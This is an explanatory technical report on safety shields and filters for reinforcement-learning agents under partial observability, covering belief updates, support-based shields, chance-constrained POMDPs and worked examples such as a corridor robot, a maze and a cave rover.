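# Shields and safety filters defined over belief states under partial observability

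## What are shields, belief states and partial observability?

A shield checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces the ones that could lead to harm. The agent might be a delivery drone, an aircraft that taxis by camera, or any program trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. "Shield" is the usual word when the model has a finite list of states and actions. Engineers in continuous control, where positions and speeds vary smoothly, mostly say "safety filter". *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted motor racing, defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failures.

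Whether an action is dangerous depends on the state of the world, but the agent's observations often do not fully reveal that state. This is called partial observability. A shield then has to work from a belief state, a probability distribution over possible states of the world, which the agent computes from its past actions and observations.

### Shields when the state is visible

Shields are easiest to understand when the system's state is fully observable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the controller must leave the valve in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even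 though the tank still has room, because an open valve could add 6 litres before the controller may close it again.

To find such limits, a program works backwards from the failures. In the version that Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe, it starts with the set of unsafe states. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into that set no matter what the agent does, and repeats this until no new states turn up. The shield lets through only those actions that are certain to keep the agent among the remaining states. Formally it is a map

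$$\Omega : S \to 2^A$$

from each state in the set $S$ to a subset of the actions $A$. An action in that subset is an admitted action. If the subset is empty, the agent is stuck, and the designer needs some fallback, such as braking or landing. A shield can hand the agent the list of admitted actions in advance, or it can wait for the agent's choice and overwrite it only if it is unsafe. Either way it leaves safe choices alone.

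Adding a penalty for dangerous actions to the reward may not prevent them, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh the penalty. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, point out that a shielded agent does not face this trade-off, since the shield blocks the action whatever the reward. An agent without a shield also has to take the dangerous action to learn about the penalty. In their experiments, agents without a shield sometimes behaved unsafely even after training. Alshiekh and colleagues considered combining a shield with a penalty, so that the shield corrects the action and the agent is still punished for proposing it. They note that even then, nothing guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

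Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated delivery task in which a drone must avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model represents as trying to collide with it. The unshielded learner had many collisions before it learned to avoid them. The shielded learner had none and learned the task in a fraction of the time. Unlike a penalty, however, a shield needs a model of the environment, and most of the difficulties under partial observability come from that model.

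### The POMDP and the corridor

The standard model for acting without seeing the state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The mathematics goes back to control theory, to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP is a tuple $(S, A, T, R, O, Z, b_0)$, where

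- $S$ is a set of states and $A$ a set of actions;
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the transition probability, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $O$ is a set of observations, and $Z(s',a,o)$ is the observation probability, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- $b_0$ is the prior, the belief before anything has happened.

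"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Some versions also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot stands before a corridor that has two possible states, "clear" and "blocked". The robot can look, turn back or enter, and entering a blocked corridor counts as a failure. Looking returns a reading, "clear" or "blocked", from a detector that is right 95% of the time in either state. Before the first look the robot has no information about the state, so the prior is 0.5 for each. This example closely resembles the tiger problem in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper, where an agent listens, with 85% accuracy, to work out which of two doors has a tiger behind it.

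The 95% figure is an entry in $Z$ that someone had to measure or guess, which is a substantial job in realistic systems. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) considers a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. A neural network turns each image into one of a finite number of outputs, and the shield's designers treat that output as the observation. A table of probabilities, one for each pair of true state and output, then has to account for the effects of lighting, lenses and the network's mistakes. The designers estimate these probabilities from labelled images.

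The accuracy of the observations matters a lot. In the tiger problem, the best long-run plan is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five.

### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Its new belief $b'$ follows from Bayes' rule:

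$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum on the right uses the old belief and the transition model to predict how likely each state is after the action. The factor $Z$ weights each predicted state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the total of those weighted values over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

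The robot now looks once and gets the reading "clear". Looking does not change the corridor, so the prediction is still 0.5 for each state. Weighting gives $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ for "blocked", since the detector gives a false "clear" 5% of the time, and $0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$ for "clear". The two add up to 0.5, so the belief in "blocked" falls from 0.5 to $0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05$.

A second "clear" reading would lower the belief to about 0.003, while a "blocked" reading would return it to 0.5 because the two readings cancel out. The prediction step left the belief unchanged here because the corridor did not change. If people sometimes leave crates in it, so that a clear corridor has a 10% chance of becoming blocked between looks, the belief first rises from 0.05 to 0.145, and the second "clear" lowers it only to about 0.009. Old readings are less informative when the world changes, which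 is one reason *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and embodied AI, includes fresh state estimates among the things a safety filter needs.

The calculation fits on one line with two states, but with continuous positions and speeds it usually has no exact solution, so engineers store the belief in a compact form. A Kalman filter represents it as a bell curve, with a mean for the best estimate and a covariance for the spread around it. A particle filter represents it as a collection of weighted samples, each a guess at the full state. The choice matters when the probability is concentrated in separate places. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, which no single bell curve describes well. Zimmermann's lecture slides, *Particle filter*, note that samples can represent a distribution of any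 shape.

In this report, the belief model means the list of states, the prior, the transition and observation probabilities, and any approximation used to compute the belief.

### From beliefs to admitted actions

When the state is hidden, the shield cannot use the map $\Omega$ directly, because it does not receive $s$ as input. It does receive the history of actions and observations. Scarbro and Mangal therefore define a shield under imperfect perception as a map from finite histories to sets of admitted actions.

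Histories grow without limit, though, so a practical shield has to keep a summary, and the full belief is sufficient. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that, given a properly computed belief, the earlier actions and observations hold no further information about the current state. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The latest observation alone is not enough, because a robot relying on it must act identically in every place that looks the same. The single most probable state is not enough either, because "clear" is the most probable state whether the belief in "blocked" is 0.45 or 0.003, and a shield should treat those cases differently.

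In the corridor, the shield can allow "enter" whenever the belief in "blocked" is at most 0.1. At the start it allows only looking and turning back, and after one "clear" reading it also allows entering. If the limit were 0.01, the robot would have to look again before entering. Some shields, such as those of Carr and colleagues and of *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), ignore the probabilities and use only the belief support, which is the set of states whose probability under the belief is above zero.

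A theory of such shields is possible because beliefs behave like the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, called the belief MDP. The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the observation, and the present belief also determines how likely each observation is. For example, from a belief of 0.05 in "blocked", another look has a 90.5% chance of moving the belief to about 0.003 and a 9.5% chance of moving it to 0.5. The agent can observe the state of the belief MDP completely because it computes the belief itself. In principle, a shield can therefore be built as it was for the water tank, by marking some beliefs as unacceptable, working backwards, and allowing only the actions that avoid them. In practice this is much harder, because even two states give infinitely many beliefs, and finding the best policy over them is in general undecidable, meaning that no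 algorithm can do it for every POMDP.

### What the guarantee is about

The belief MDP needs its own reward function, and the natural choice is the original reward averaged over the belief, $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks odd, since the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They explain that this is harmless when the transition and observation models are correct, because the belief then gives the true probability of each state and the average is the true expected reward.

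If the reward is replaced with a cost of 1 for failure and 0 for anything else, the same formula gives the probability of failure under the belief. A probabilistic shield over beliefs keeps this probability low, but the same worry applies. The shield certifies that an action fails with probability at most some bound under the belief the agent has computed. The harm depends on the actual state of the world, such as whether there is a crate in the corridor, regardless of what the robot believes.

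Suppose the shield allows entry when the robot's belief that the corridor is blocked is 0.05. If the 95% figure and the prior are right, about 5 in 100 of the corridors the robot enters after a single "clear" reading will be blocked, which is the risk the designer accepted. If the detector is right only 80% of the time, about 20 in 100 will be blocked. The robot computes 0.05 in both cases, so the shield allows entry with the same certificate.

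Shields for fully observable environments also depend on their models. In *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) says the method's central assumption is that an accurate world model is available. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any run in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the shield, so the proof gives no guarantee for such runs. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

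Partial observability makes a shield more dependent on its model. Under full observability, if the tank fills faster than the model allows, the shield still measures the real level a second later and starts again from there. A shield over beliefs has no such measurement, so it uses the same model to estimate the current level and to forecast future ones. Each belief is the prior for the next, which carries errors forward. Later observations may correct an error, but the model also determines how much weight they get.

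So when does a limit on the probability of failure under the computed belief also limit how often the agent fails in the world?

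## How can a shield guarantee safety when it knows only which states are possible?

Carr and colleagues built a shield that avoids relying on wrong probabilities by using none. It tracks only the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in, and allows an action only if it is safe in every one of those states. The safety guarantee holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly wrong, but only as long as the set contains the true state. The shield also cannot allow an action that is unsafe in one of the possible states, even if that state is unlikely.

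### Tracking the possible states

The support follows from a stripped-down version of Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent has support $B$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. The new support is

$$B' = \{\, s' \in S : Z(s',a,o) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ T(s,a,s') > 0 \ \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

The update keeps every state that the action can lead to from some state in $B$ and in which the observation can occur. It depends only on whether each probability is zero, so the designer can supply a graph of possible transitions without probabilities.

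This makes the shield strict. In the corridor, a detector that is right 95% of the time can return "clear" in either state, so the support stays at {clear, blocked} however often the robot looks, and the shield never allows "enter". A reading helps only if it rules out a state, which is why Scarbro and Mangal argue that support shields may be too conservative to use with noisy neural perception.

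### Winning supports

As with the water tank, it is not enough to check that the next state is safe. Carr and colleagues therefore rely on a method from Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, which looks all the way ahead. The designer names a set of bad states to avoid and a set of goal states to reach. A policy is winning from a belief if the probability of ever reaching a bad state is zero and the probability of eventually reaching a goal state is one. A support is winning if some policy wins from it, and a winning region $W$ is a set of winning supports. The shield admits

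$$\nu(B) = \{\, a : \text{every support that can follow } B \text{ after } a \text{ lies in } W \,\}$$

Junges and colleagues use a small maze as an example:

```
 1   2   3   4   5
 6       7       8
 9      10      11
```

The robot moves one cell at a time and observes only which neighbouring cells are open. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look identical, since each is open to the north and south. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad.

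Suppose the robot knows only that it is in the middle row, so its support is {6, 7, 8}. Going south might end in 9 or 11, so the shield blocks it. Going north leads to 1, 3 or 5, which the robot can tell apart by their openings, so the next support is {1}, {3} or {5}. All three are winning, because once the robot knows its position, it can go to 3, then down through 7 to the goal. The shield therefore allows only "north".

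If the robot later comes down from 3 to 7, its support is {7} and the shield allows "south". The robot's observation is the same as at the start, when going south could have been fatal, but the support also reflects the earlier moves.

### Why the probabilities drop out

Two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not. To see why, fix a policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from the history of observations and actions. Its probability of failure from belief $b$ is a weighted average over the possible starting states:

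$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\pi(\text{bad}) = \sum_{s \in S} b(s)\, \Pr\nolimits_s^\pi(\text{bad})$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if $\Pr_s^\pi(\text{bad})$ is zero for every state $s$ with $b(s) > 0$. Changing the weights while keeping them positive leaves the sum at zero. The same argument works for reaching the goal with probability one, since a weighted average of probabilities equals one only if each of them does. It fails for any limit in between, such as a 10% risk, because whether the sum stays within the limit can then depend on the weights.

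This is also why the problem is decidable, while optimal planning is not. Optimal planning has to account for expected reward, which depends on the exact probabilities in a belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. A model with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ supports, so a program can in principle treat each support as a state of a fully observable Markov decision process. It starts with the supports that contain no bad state. It then repeatedly discards those from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining support, and those from which no path through the remaining supports reaches the goal, until there are none left to discard.

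The problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be solved in time exponential in the size of the model and is as hard as any other problem that can. The number of supports grows quickly in practice. One of Junges and colleagues' benchmarks, in which a robot collects rocks on a grid, has 816 states and about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ supports. They use a constraint solver to find simple policies that win from some supports, then reuse those policies as shortcuts in the search for more, which avoids listing all the supports. This took about 13 minutes on the rock benchmark, while a standard model checker did not finish within the 15-minute limit. The method can miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

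### Reaching the goal

A shield can keep an agent where the goal is reachable, but it cannot make the agent go there. In the maze, a robot at 7 can move back and forth between 7 and 3 forever without breaking any rule. Guaranteeing that the agent reaches the goal therefore requires assuming fairness, which means that if the agent returns to a support infinitely often, it also takes every admitted action there infinitely often. An agent that gives each admitted action some fixed positive probability is fair.

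The proof by Junges and colleagues relies on there being finitely many supports, so an agent that never stops must keep returning to some of them. From each of these, a path through the winning region leads to the goal, and a fair agent eventually follows it. Many learning agents are fair while they explore, but one that settles on a single action per situation after training may not be. An unfair agent would still be guaranteed to avoid bad states, but not to reach the goal.

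Even a fair agent may take a long time to reach its goal. In Evade, a task from the experiments below, the agent must reach an exit while a faster robot moves around. An agent choosing at random among admitted actions reached the exit in only 8% of episodes.

If the designer asks only for avoidance, fairness is unnecessary. But Carr and colleagues warn that such a shield may leave the agent stuck, and it may also let the agent enter states from which it cannot reach the goal. To keep the agent from getting stuck, Junges and colleagues require the region to be deadlock-free, meaning that every support in it must have at least one action after which all possible next supports are also in the region.

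### What the model has to get right

Carr and colleagues prove two theorems about shields computed from a partial model, whose transition probabilities $T'$ may differ from the true probabilities $T$.

For a shield that both avoids bad states and reaches the goal, the model must contain exactly the true set of transitions:

$$T(s,a,s') > 0 \iff T'(s,a,s') > 0$$

For a shield that only avoids bad states, the model must contain every true transition and may contain others:

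$$T(s,a,s') > 0 \implies T'(s,a,s') > 0$$

The paper's formal definition correctly requires the model to include every transition that can occur in reality. The sentence introducing the second theorem reverses this condition and says that every transition in the model must exist in reality. The published version contains the same error. A model that listed a few harmless transitions and omitted every dangerous one would satisfy the reversed condition, but a shield built from it would give no protection.

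Extra transitions in the model preserve the guarantee of avoiding unsafe states because they can only enlarge the tracked support. A policy that is safe when started from any state in a set is also safe when started from any state in a subset, so whatever the shield allows for the larger support is safe for the true one. However, extra transitions can break the guarantee of reaching the goal. Suppose the model includes a door that sometimes opens by itself, and in reality it never does. The shield may let the agent into a room whose only exit is that door, and the agent will remain safe but never reach the goal.

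Both theorems also assume that the model and the world have the same states, initial distribution and observation function. The detector's exact accuracy no longer matters, but the designer still has to know which readings can occur in which states.

Knowing only which transitions are possible takes much less information than a full POMDP requires. An engineer may well know that a wheel can slip by at most one cell without knowing how often it does. But this knowledge has to be certain, and data alone cannot make it so. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), which studies fully observable systems, points out that samples cannot prove a transition impossible, even if it has never occurred in many trials. For example, a transition with probability 0.001 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials.

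The usual workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Enough data can then show, with high confidence, that every transition has been observed. The resulting guarantee depends on the assumed minimum and holds with high confidence, rather than with certainty as in the support shield's theorems.

A cautious designer can instead add every transition that seems remotely possible to the model. The supports then grow, and the shield blocks more actions. If the model allows any state to follow any other, and some state is bad, the shield blocks every action.

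### When the true state drops out

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes a robot with a noisy position sensor on a slippery grid. Each move takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. It starts in the first cell of the top row, and the fifth cell contains an obstacle. After one move east, the robot may be in cell 2 or cell 3. A second move east could take it to cell 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks that move. If the shield omitted cell 3 from the robot's possible positions after the first move, it could allow the second move even though the robot might hit the obstacle.

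If the designer's model leaves out slipping, the tracked support after the first move is {2}, and the shield allows another move east because the model predicts that the robot will reach cell 3. But if the robot slipped to cell 3 on the first move, the second can carry it into the obstacle. Two slips in a row have probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though the shield's guarantee implies zero risk. The sensor may not reveal the mistake, because in Sheng and colleagues' example it can read "cell 3" in both cell 2 and cell 3.

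A sensor reading that the model treats as "impossible" can cause the same failure. In the maze, the robot is in cell 6 and the support is {6, 7, 8}. The robot goes north to cell 1, where the sensor correctly reports openings to the east and south but wrongly reports one to the west. Only cell 3 has those three openings, so the support becomes {3}. The shield admits "south", which would lead from 3 to 7 but actually returns the robot to 6. Cells 6 and 7 look the same, so the next reading doesn't reveal the error. The shield admits "south" again, and the robot enters the bad cell 9.

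In both cases the shield applies its rule correctly to a set that no longer contains the true state, so the proof does not cover what happens next. Later observations may not restore the true state to the set, since each update starts from the previous support and keeps only states that can follow from it.

The robot can sometimes detect the error. If the maze robot had started with support {6, 8}, the model would have predicted cell 1 or 5 after the move north. Neither has three openings, so the same false reading would have left the support empty. An empty support proves that the model is wrong somewhere, and the robot can then switch to its fallback. But the model can also be wrong when the support is not empty, as the other two cases show.

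Even if the model is perfect, the true state can be omitted when the software approximates the support. Sheng and colleagues use POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures from sampled states. Their shield checks the samples instead of the full support, and they acknowledge that the samples might miss unsafe states. They start with 10,000 samples. That many independent samples would miss a state with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 90% of the time. More samples make such omissions rarer but don't make the guarantee absolute. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, use the same kind of planner but avoid the problem by storing the exact support alongside the samples.

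### What happened in the learning experiments

Carr and colleagues tested their shield in six simulated grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or reaching an exit without meeting a patrol. They trained several deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward. For REINFORCE, they counted safety violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode, and averaged the counts over the six tasks.

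| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the safety rule in about 63% of training episodes. Phasing the shield out worked far better than removing it all at once, so the agent evidently learned much of what the shield had enforced, though not all of it.

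The theorem predicts these zeros. In these simulations the shield's transition graph matches the environment, so the experiments check that the method works when its assumption holds. They do not test how often a designer would get the graph right.

The shield's effect on performance depended on the task. In the maze of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, which gave the learning algorithm many more successes to learn from. In Evade, the shield made little difference to the reward because most of the actions it blocked had only a small chance of ending in a collision.

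In a refuelling task with very short episodes, the unshielded agent did better. It risked running out of fuel on the way to the goal and often got there, while the shielded agent had to turn back to recharge because the shield blocks that risk, however small.

Ajdarów and colleagues found the same pattern with agents that must never run out of battery. Their agents can read the battery level but not their exact position, and the shield stores the lowest level at which each action is safe for each support. They prove that the shield is exact, meaning that it blocks no action that a safe, goal-reaching policy would take. On four grids for a simulated underwater vehicle, every shielded run kept some charge, compared with 61% of unshielded runs on the smallest grid and 4% to 8% on the others. In a simulation of an electric car in Manhattan, the shield raised the share of runs that kept some charge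 from 99% to 100% but lowered the share that reached the goal from 56% to 50%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an empty battery is, which a support shield doesn't let the designer specify.

### Larger models

Computing one winning region for the whole model soon becomes too slow, so two groups split the model into parts.

Sheng and colleagues use what they call a factored shield, which treats each room in the grid as a separate small POMDP. They first compute the winning region for the room that contains the goal. The cells through which the robot can safely enter that room then serve as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and so on back to the start. In a rock-sampling task with 1.2 million states, this method produced a working shield, although computing a single winning region had exceeded the one-hour limit. No shielded run in any of their tasks entered an unsafe state.

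They also found that the planner's average return depends on where it applies the shield. If the shield only removes unsafe actions from the immediate choice, the planner still estimates the value of the remaining actions using simulations that contain many unsafe ones. In one refuelling task, this gave an average return of −262. Applying the shield inside the simulations as well raised the average to 905.

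Splitting the model into parts can miss safe plans that cross between them. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which the robot has just entered a room and cannot go forward without risking an obstacle. It can, however, step back through the door and try again until a slip carries it past the danger. An analysis of the whole grid finds this plan, but the room-by-room analysis does not, because neither room on its own offers a sure way to its goal. The room-by-room analysis therefore marks a winning position as losing, which restricts the agent more than necessary but does not make it less safe.

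*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* splits the model in a similar way. Each part includes its own states and the border states that the agent could step into. Each part gets its own shield, and the agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. The paper proves that the combination avoids every bad state, because any state the agent could enter next belongs to a part whose shield has already checked it. The theorem does not guarantee that an allowed action always exists. If the agent might be in either of two parts, and one shield allows only "left" while the other allows only "right", the agent has no allowed action.

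In the experiments, agents with the combined shields had no violations. They reached the goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% under a single shield and 25% with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded 95% of the time. The abstract describes the environments as two orders of magnitude larger than those other methods can handle, but the reported state counts show a smaller gain. In a pursuit task, the single shield reached 9,690 states and the combined shields reached 49,235, about five times as many. In the maze of traps, the single shield reached 257 and the combined shields 401.

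## What does it mean to limit the probability of failure from a belief?

A support shield never lets the corridor robot enter, so a designer who wants the robot to get through has to accept some risk and state how much. The usual way to do this is with a chance-constrained POMDP. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define one by adding two things to an ordinary POMDP: a failure set $\mathcal{F}$ of state-action pairs, such as entering a blocked corridor, and a limit $\Delta$ on the probability of failure. The planner then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

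$$\max_\pi V^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big((s_t,a_t) \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t \mid b_0\big) \le \Delta$$

Here $V^\pi(b_0)$ is the expected total reward from the initial belief, and the probability in the constraint is the execution risk of $\pi$. A chance constraint lets the designer state an acceptable failure rate directly, as industries such as aviation often do in their requirements, instead of searching for a penalty that produces one.

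### Three readings of "at most 10%"

A 10% limit on the probability of failure can apply to each step, to the whole run, or to the rest of the run from every later belief. These limits are easy to confuse but permit very different behaviour.

A per-step limit restricts the probability that each action, taken alone, will fail, here to at most 10%. The rule that let the robot enter whenever its belief in "blocked" was at most 0.1 is a per-step limit. The risks add up over time. A robot that enters ten corridors, each with an independent 5% chance of being blocked, stays within the limit every time but has about a 40% chance of at least one failure.

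A whole-run limit, as in the formula above, caps the total probability of failure computed at the start. This stops the build-up, but the probability is averaged over everything the agent might observe. If some reading comes up one time in ten, a 10% limit allows the agent to fail with certainty after that reading, as long as it takes no risks otherwise.

Under a rest-of-run limit, the probability of failing at any later point must be at most 10% from every belief the agent might reach. This includes the initial belief, so a plan that meets the rest-of-run limit also meets the whole-run limit. But the rest-of-run limit may be impossible to meet, because a single bad observation can leave the agent with no option that keeps the probability of failure within 10%, even if the average over possible observations was within the limit at the start.

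The rest-of-run limit caps the total risk only if the agent sticks to its plan. Suppose the agent takes a 10% risk now and plans to take none afterwards. If it then replans with a fresh 10% allowance, and does so at every step, its total risk builds up just as it does under a per-step limit.

### Computing execution risk

A planner can compute execution risk one step at a time. Let $a$ be the action that the policy chooses at belief $b$, and let $r(b,a)$ be the probability that this action fails immediately, which is the total belief in states where $(s,a) \in \mathcal{F}$. Then

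$$\mathrm{er}(b) = r(b,a) + \big(1 - r(b,a)\big) \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid \bar b, a)\; \mathrm{er}(b'_o)$$

The planner obtains $\bar b$ by removing from $b$ the states in which $a$ fails and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It then applies Bayes' rule to $\bar b$, not $b$, to get the next belief $b'_o$. The agent can fail later only if it survives now, so the later risk must be conditional on survival.

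Suppose exactly one of two corridors is blocked, and the robot believes each is equally likely to be the blocked one. It plans to go through the first and then the second. The first entry fails with probability 0.5. If the robot gets through, the second corridor must be blocked, so the total risk is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. A planner that didn't update its belief after the first corridor would compute $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ and miss that the plan is certain to fail.

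A planner that keeps the old belief can also overestimate the risk. If the robot plans to go through the first corridor and come back the same way, surviving the outward trip proves that the corridor is clear, so the true risk is 0.5. The planner would again calculate 0.75.

RAO\*, a planner for problems with finite sets of states, actions and observations, uses this kind of conditioning. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, explain that RAO\* carries forward only the safe part of each belief and enforces the limit from every belief at which the run has not yet ended. They point out two drawbacks. The planner has to use one distribution of future observations for the reward and another for the risk. Its test for discarding actions early removes only actions that break the limit but misses some of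 them, so the planner must still check the remaining actions.

They also object to averaging over observations, because a plan that is slightly risky whatever the robot observes can have the same execution risk as a plan that is very safe after most readings and very dangerous after a few. They instead require that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over the future observations, every belief along the way assigns probability at least $\delta$ to the robot being in a safe state.

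### The rover that enters the rocky tunnel

A planner can exploit the averaging. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A brings a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5.

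Suppose the sensor reports rocks in A. The belief in "rocky" rises to 0.8, so the expected cost of entering A is 8. Tunnel B is available at no cost. The optimal policy for the constrained problem nevertheless sends the rover into A. The other reading, "no rocks", would have lowered the expected cost to 2, and the two readings are equally likely, so the average at the start is

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$$

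which is exactly the limit. Dividing the costs by 10 turns this into a chance constraint. The designer asked for at most a 50% chance of damage, and in half of all runs the rover knowingly takes an 80% chance.

Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction. A better algorithm will not prevent it, because the policy is optimal for the problem as posed, which applies the limit only at the start. Optimal policies for such problems sometimes have to randomise, mixing a plan that breaks the limit with one that stays under it. Banning randomisation does not prevent self-destruction, because the rover's policy in the cave does not randomise.

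Replanning after each reading does not fully solve the problem either. In a simplified version of the cave, the original policy earns a reward of 12 because it heads for tunnel A and goes through it regardless of the sensor reading. If the rover replans after a "rocky" reading, it turns away from A, and its average reward drops to about 6. If the first plan had accounted for this replanning, the rover would have chosen B at the outset and earned 10. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) makes the same criticism of planners that enforce a limit only from the start, because they assume future behaviour that differs from what the robot will actually do.

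The remedy that Ho and colleagues propose is to give the agent a budget that it carries with it. The budget starts at the overall limit $\hat c$ and shrinks by the expected cost $C(b_t,a_t)$ of each action:

$$d_0 = \hat c, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

At every belief the agent could reach, the expected cost of the rest of the run must be at most the remaining budget. The discount factor $\gamma$ only keeps the units consistent. Looking into tunnel A has no cost, so the rover still has a budget of 5 after either reading. If the reading is "rocky", entering A has an expected cost of 8, and the constraint rules it out. If the reading is "no rocks", the expected cost is 2, and the rover may enter.

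These recursive constraints also simplify planning. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies them, some optimal policy does not randomise. They also prove that the best plan from a given belief and budget does not depend on what the agent would have done after other readings. The next table compares their algorithm with a planner that applies the limit only at the start. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the agent exceeded its budget, followed by its average reward.

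| Task | Limit at the start only | Same planner, replanning at each step | Recursive constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped-down cave | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger problem with costs | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
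| Larger cave | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

The recursive constraints removed the overspending in every task, usually with some loss of reward. When Ho and colleagues set the limit too high to matter, their algorithm still reached only 15.3 on the medium rock task, against 24.0 for the other planner. Part of the loss therefore comes from the algorithm's slower search, which may never finish on some problems.

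The constraints still concern expected costs, so a rover with a belief of 0.5 in "rocky" may enter tunnel A and hit rocks. But it can no longer offset a risk that is too high under its current belief with the lower risk it might have faced with better luck.

### Why a shield cannot do the same

Ho and colleagues' algorithm chooses the whole policy, so it can compute what the agent would do after every possible reading. A shield receives one proposed action at a time, with no information about the agent's other choices. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that, because of this limitation, a shield cannot provide both of the classical guarantees.

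A shield is strongly safe if every agent that runs under it keeps its probability of failure within the limit. It is strongly permissive if it never interferes with an agent that would have stayed within the limit without it. When the limit is zero, the classical shield is both. But for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is provably a model with only five states for which no shield is both.

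A small example is enough for the proof. A coin toss sends the robot to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal exit, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. The question is what the shield should do when the robot is in room 1 and picks the fatal exit.

- If the shield blocks it, it interferes with a robot that would have taken the safe exit in room 2. That robot fails in exactly half of its runs, which the limit allows.
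- If the shield allows it, it must block the fatal exit in room 2, because a robot that takes the fatal exit in both rooms always fails. But then it interferes with a robot that takes the fatal exit only in room 2, which is also within the limit.

The shield's correct decision in one room depends on what the robot would have done in the other, and the shield does not have that information. The theorem concerns models in which the state is visible. Every such model is also a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, so the result applies to any general method for building shields over beliefs.

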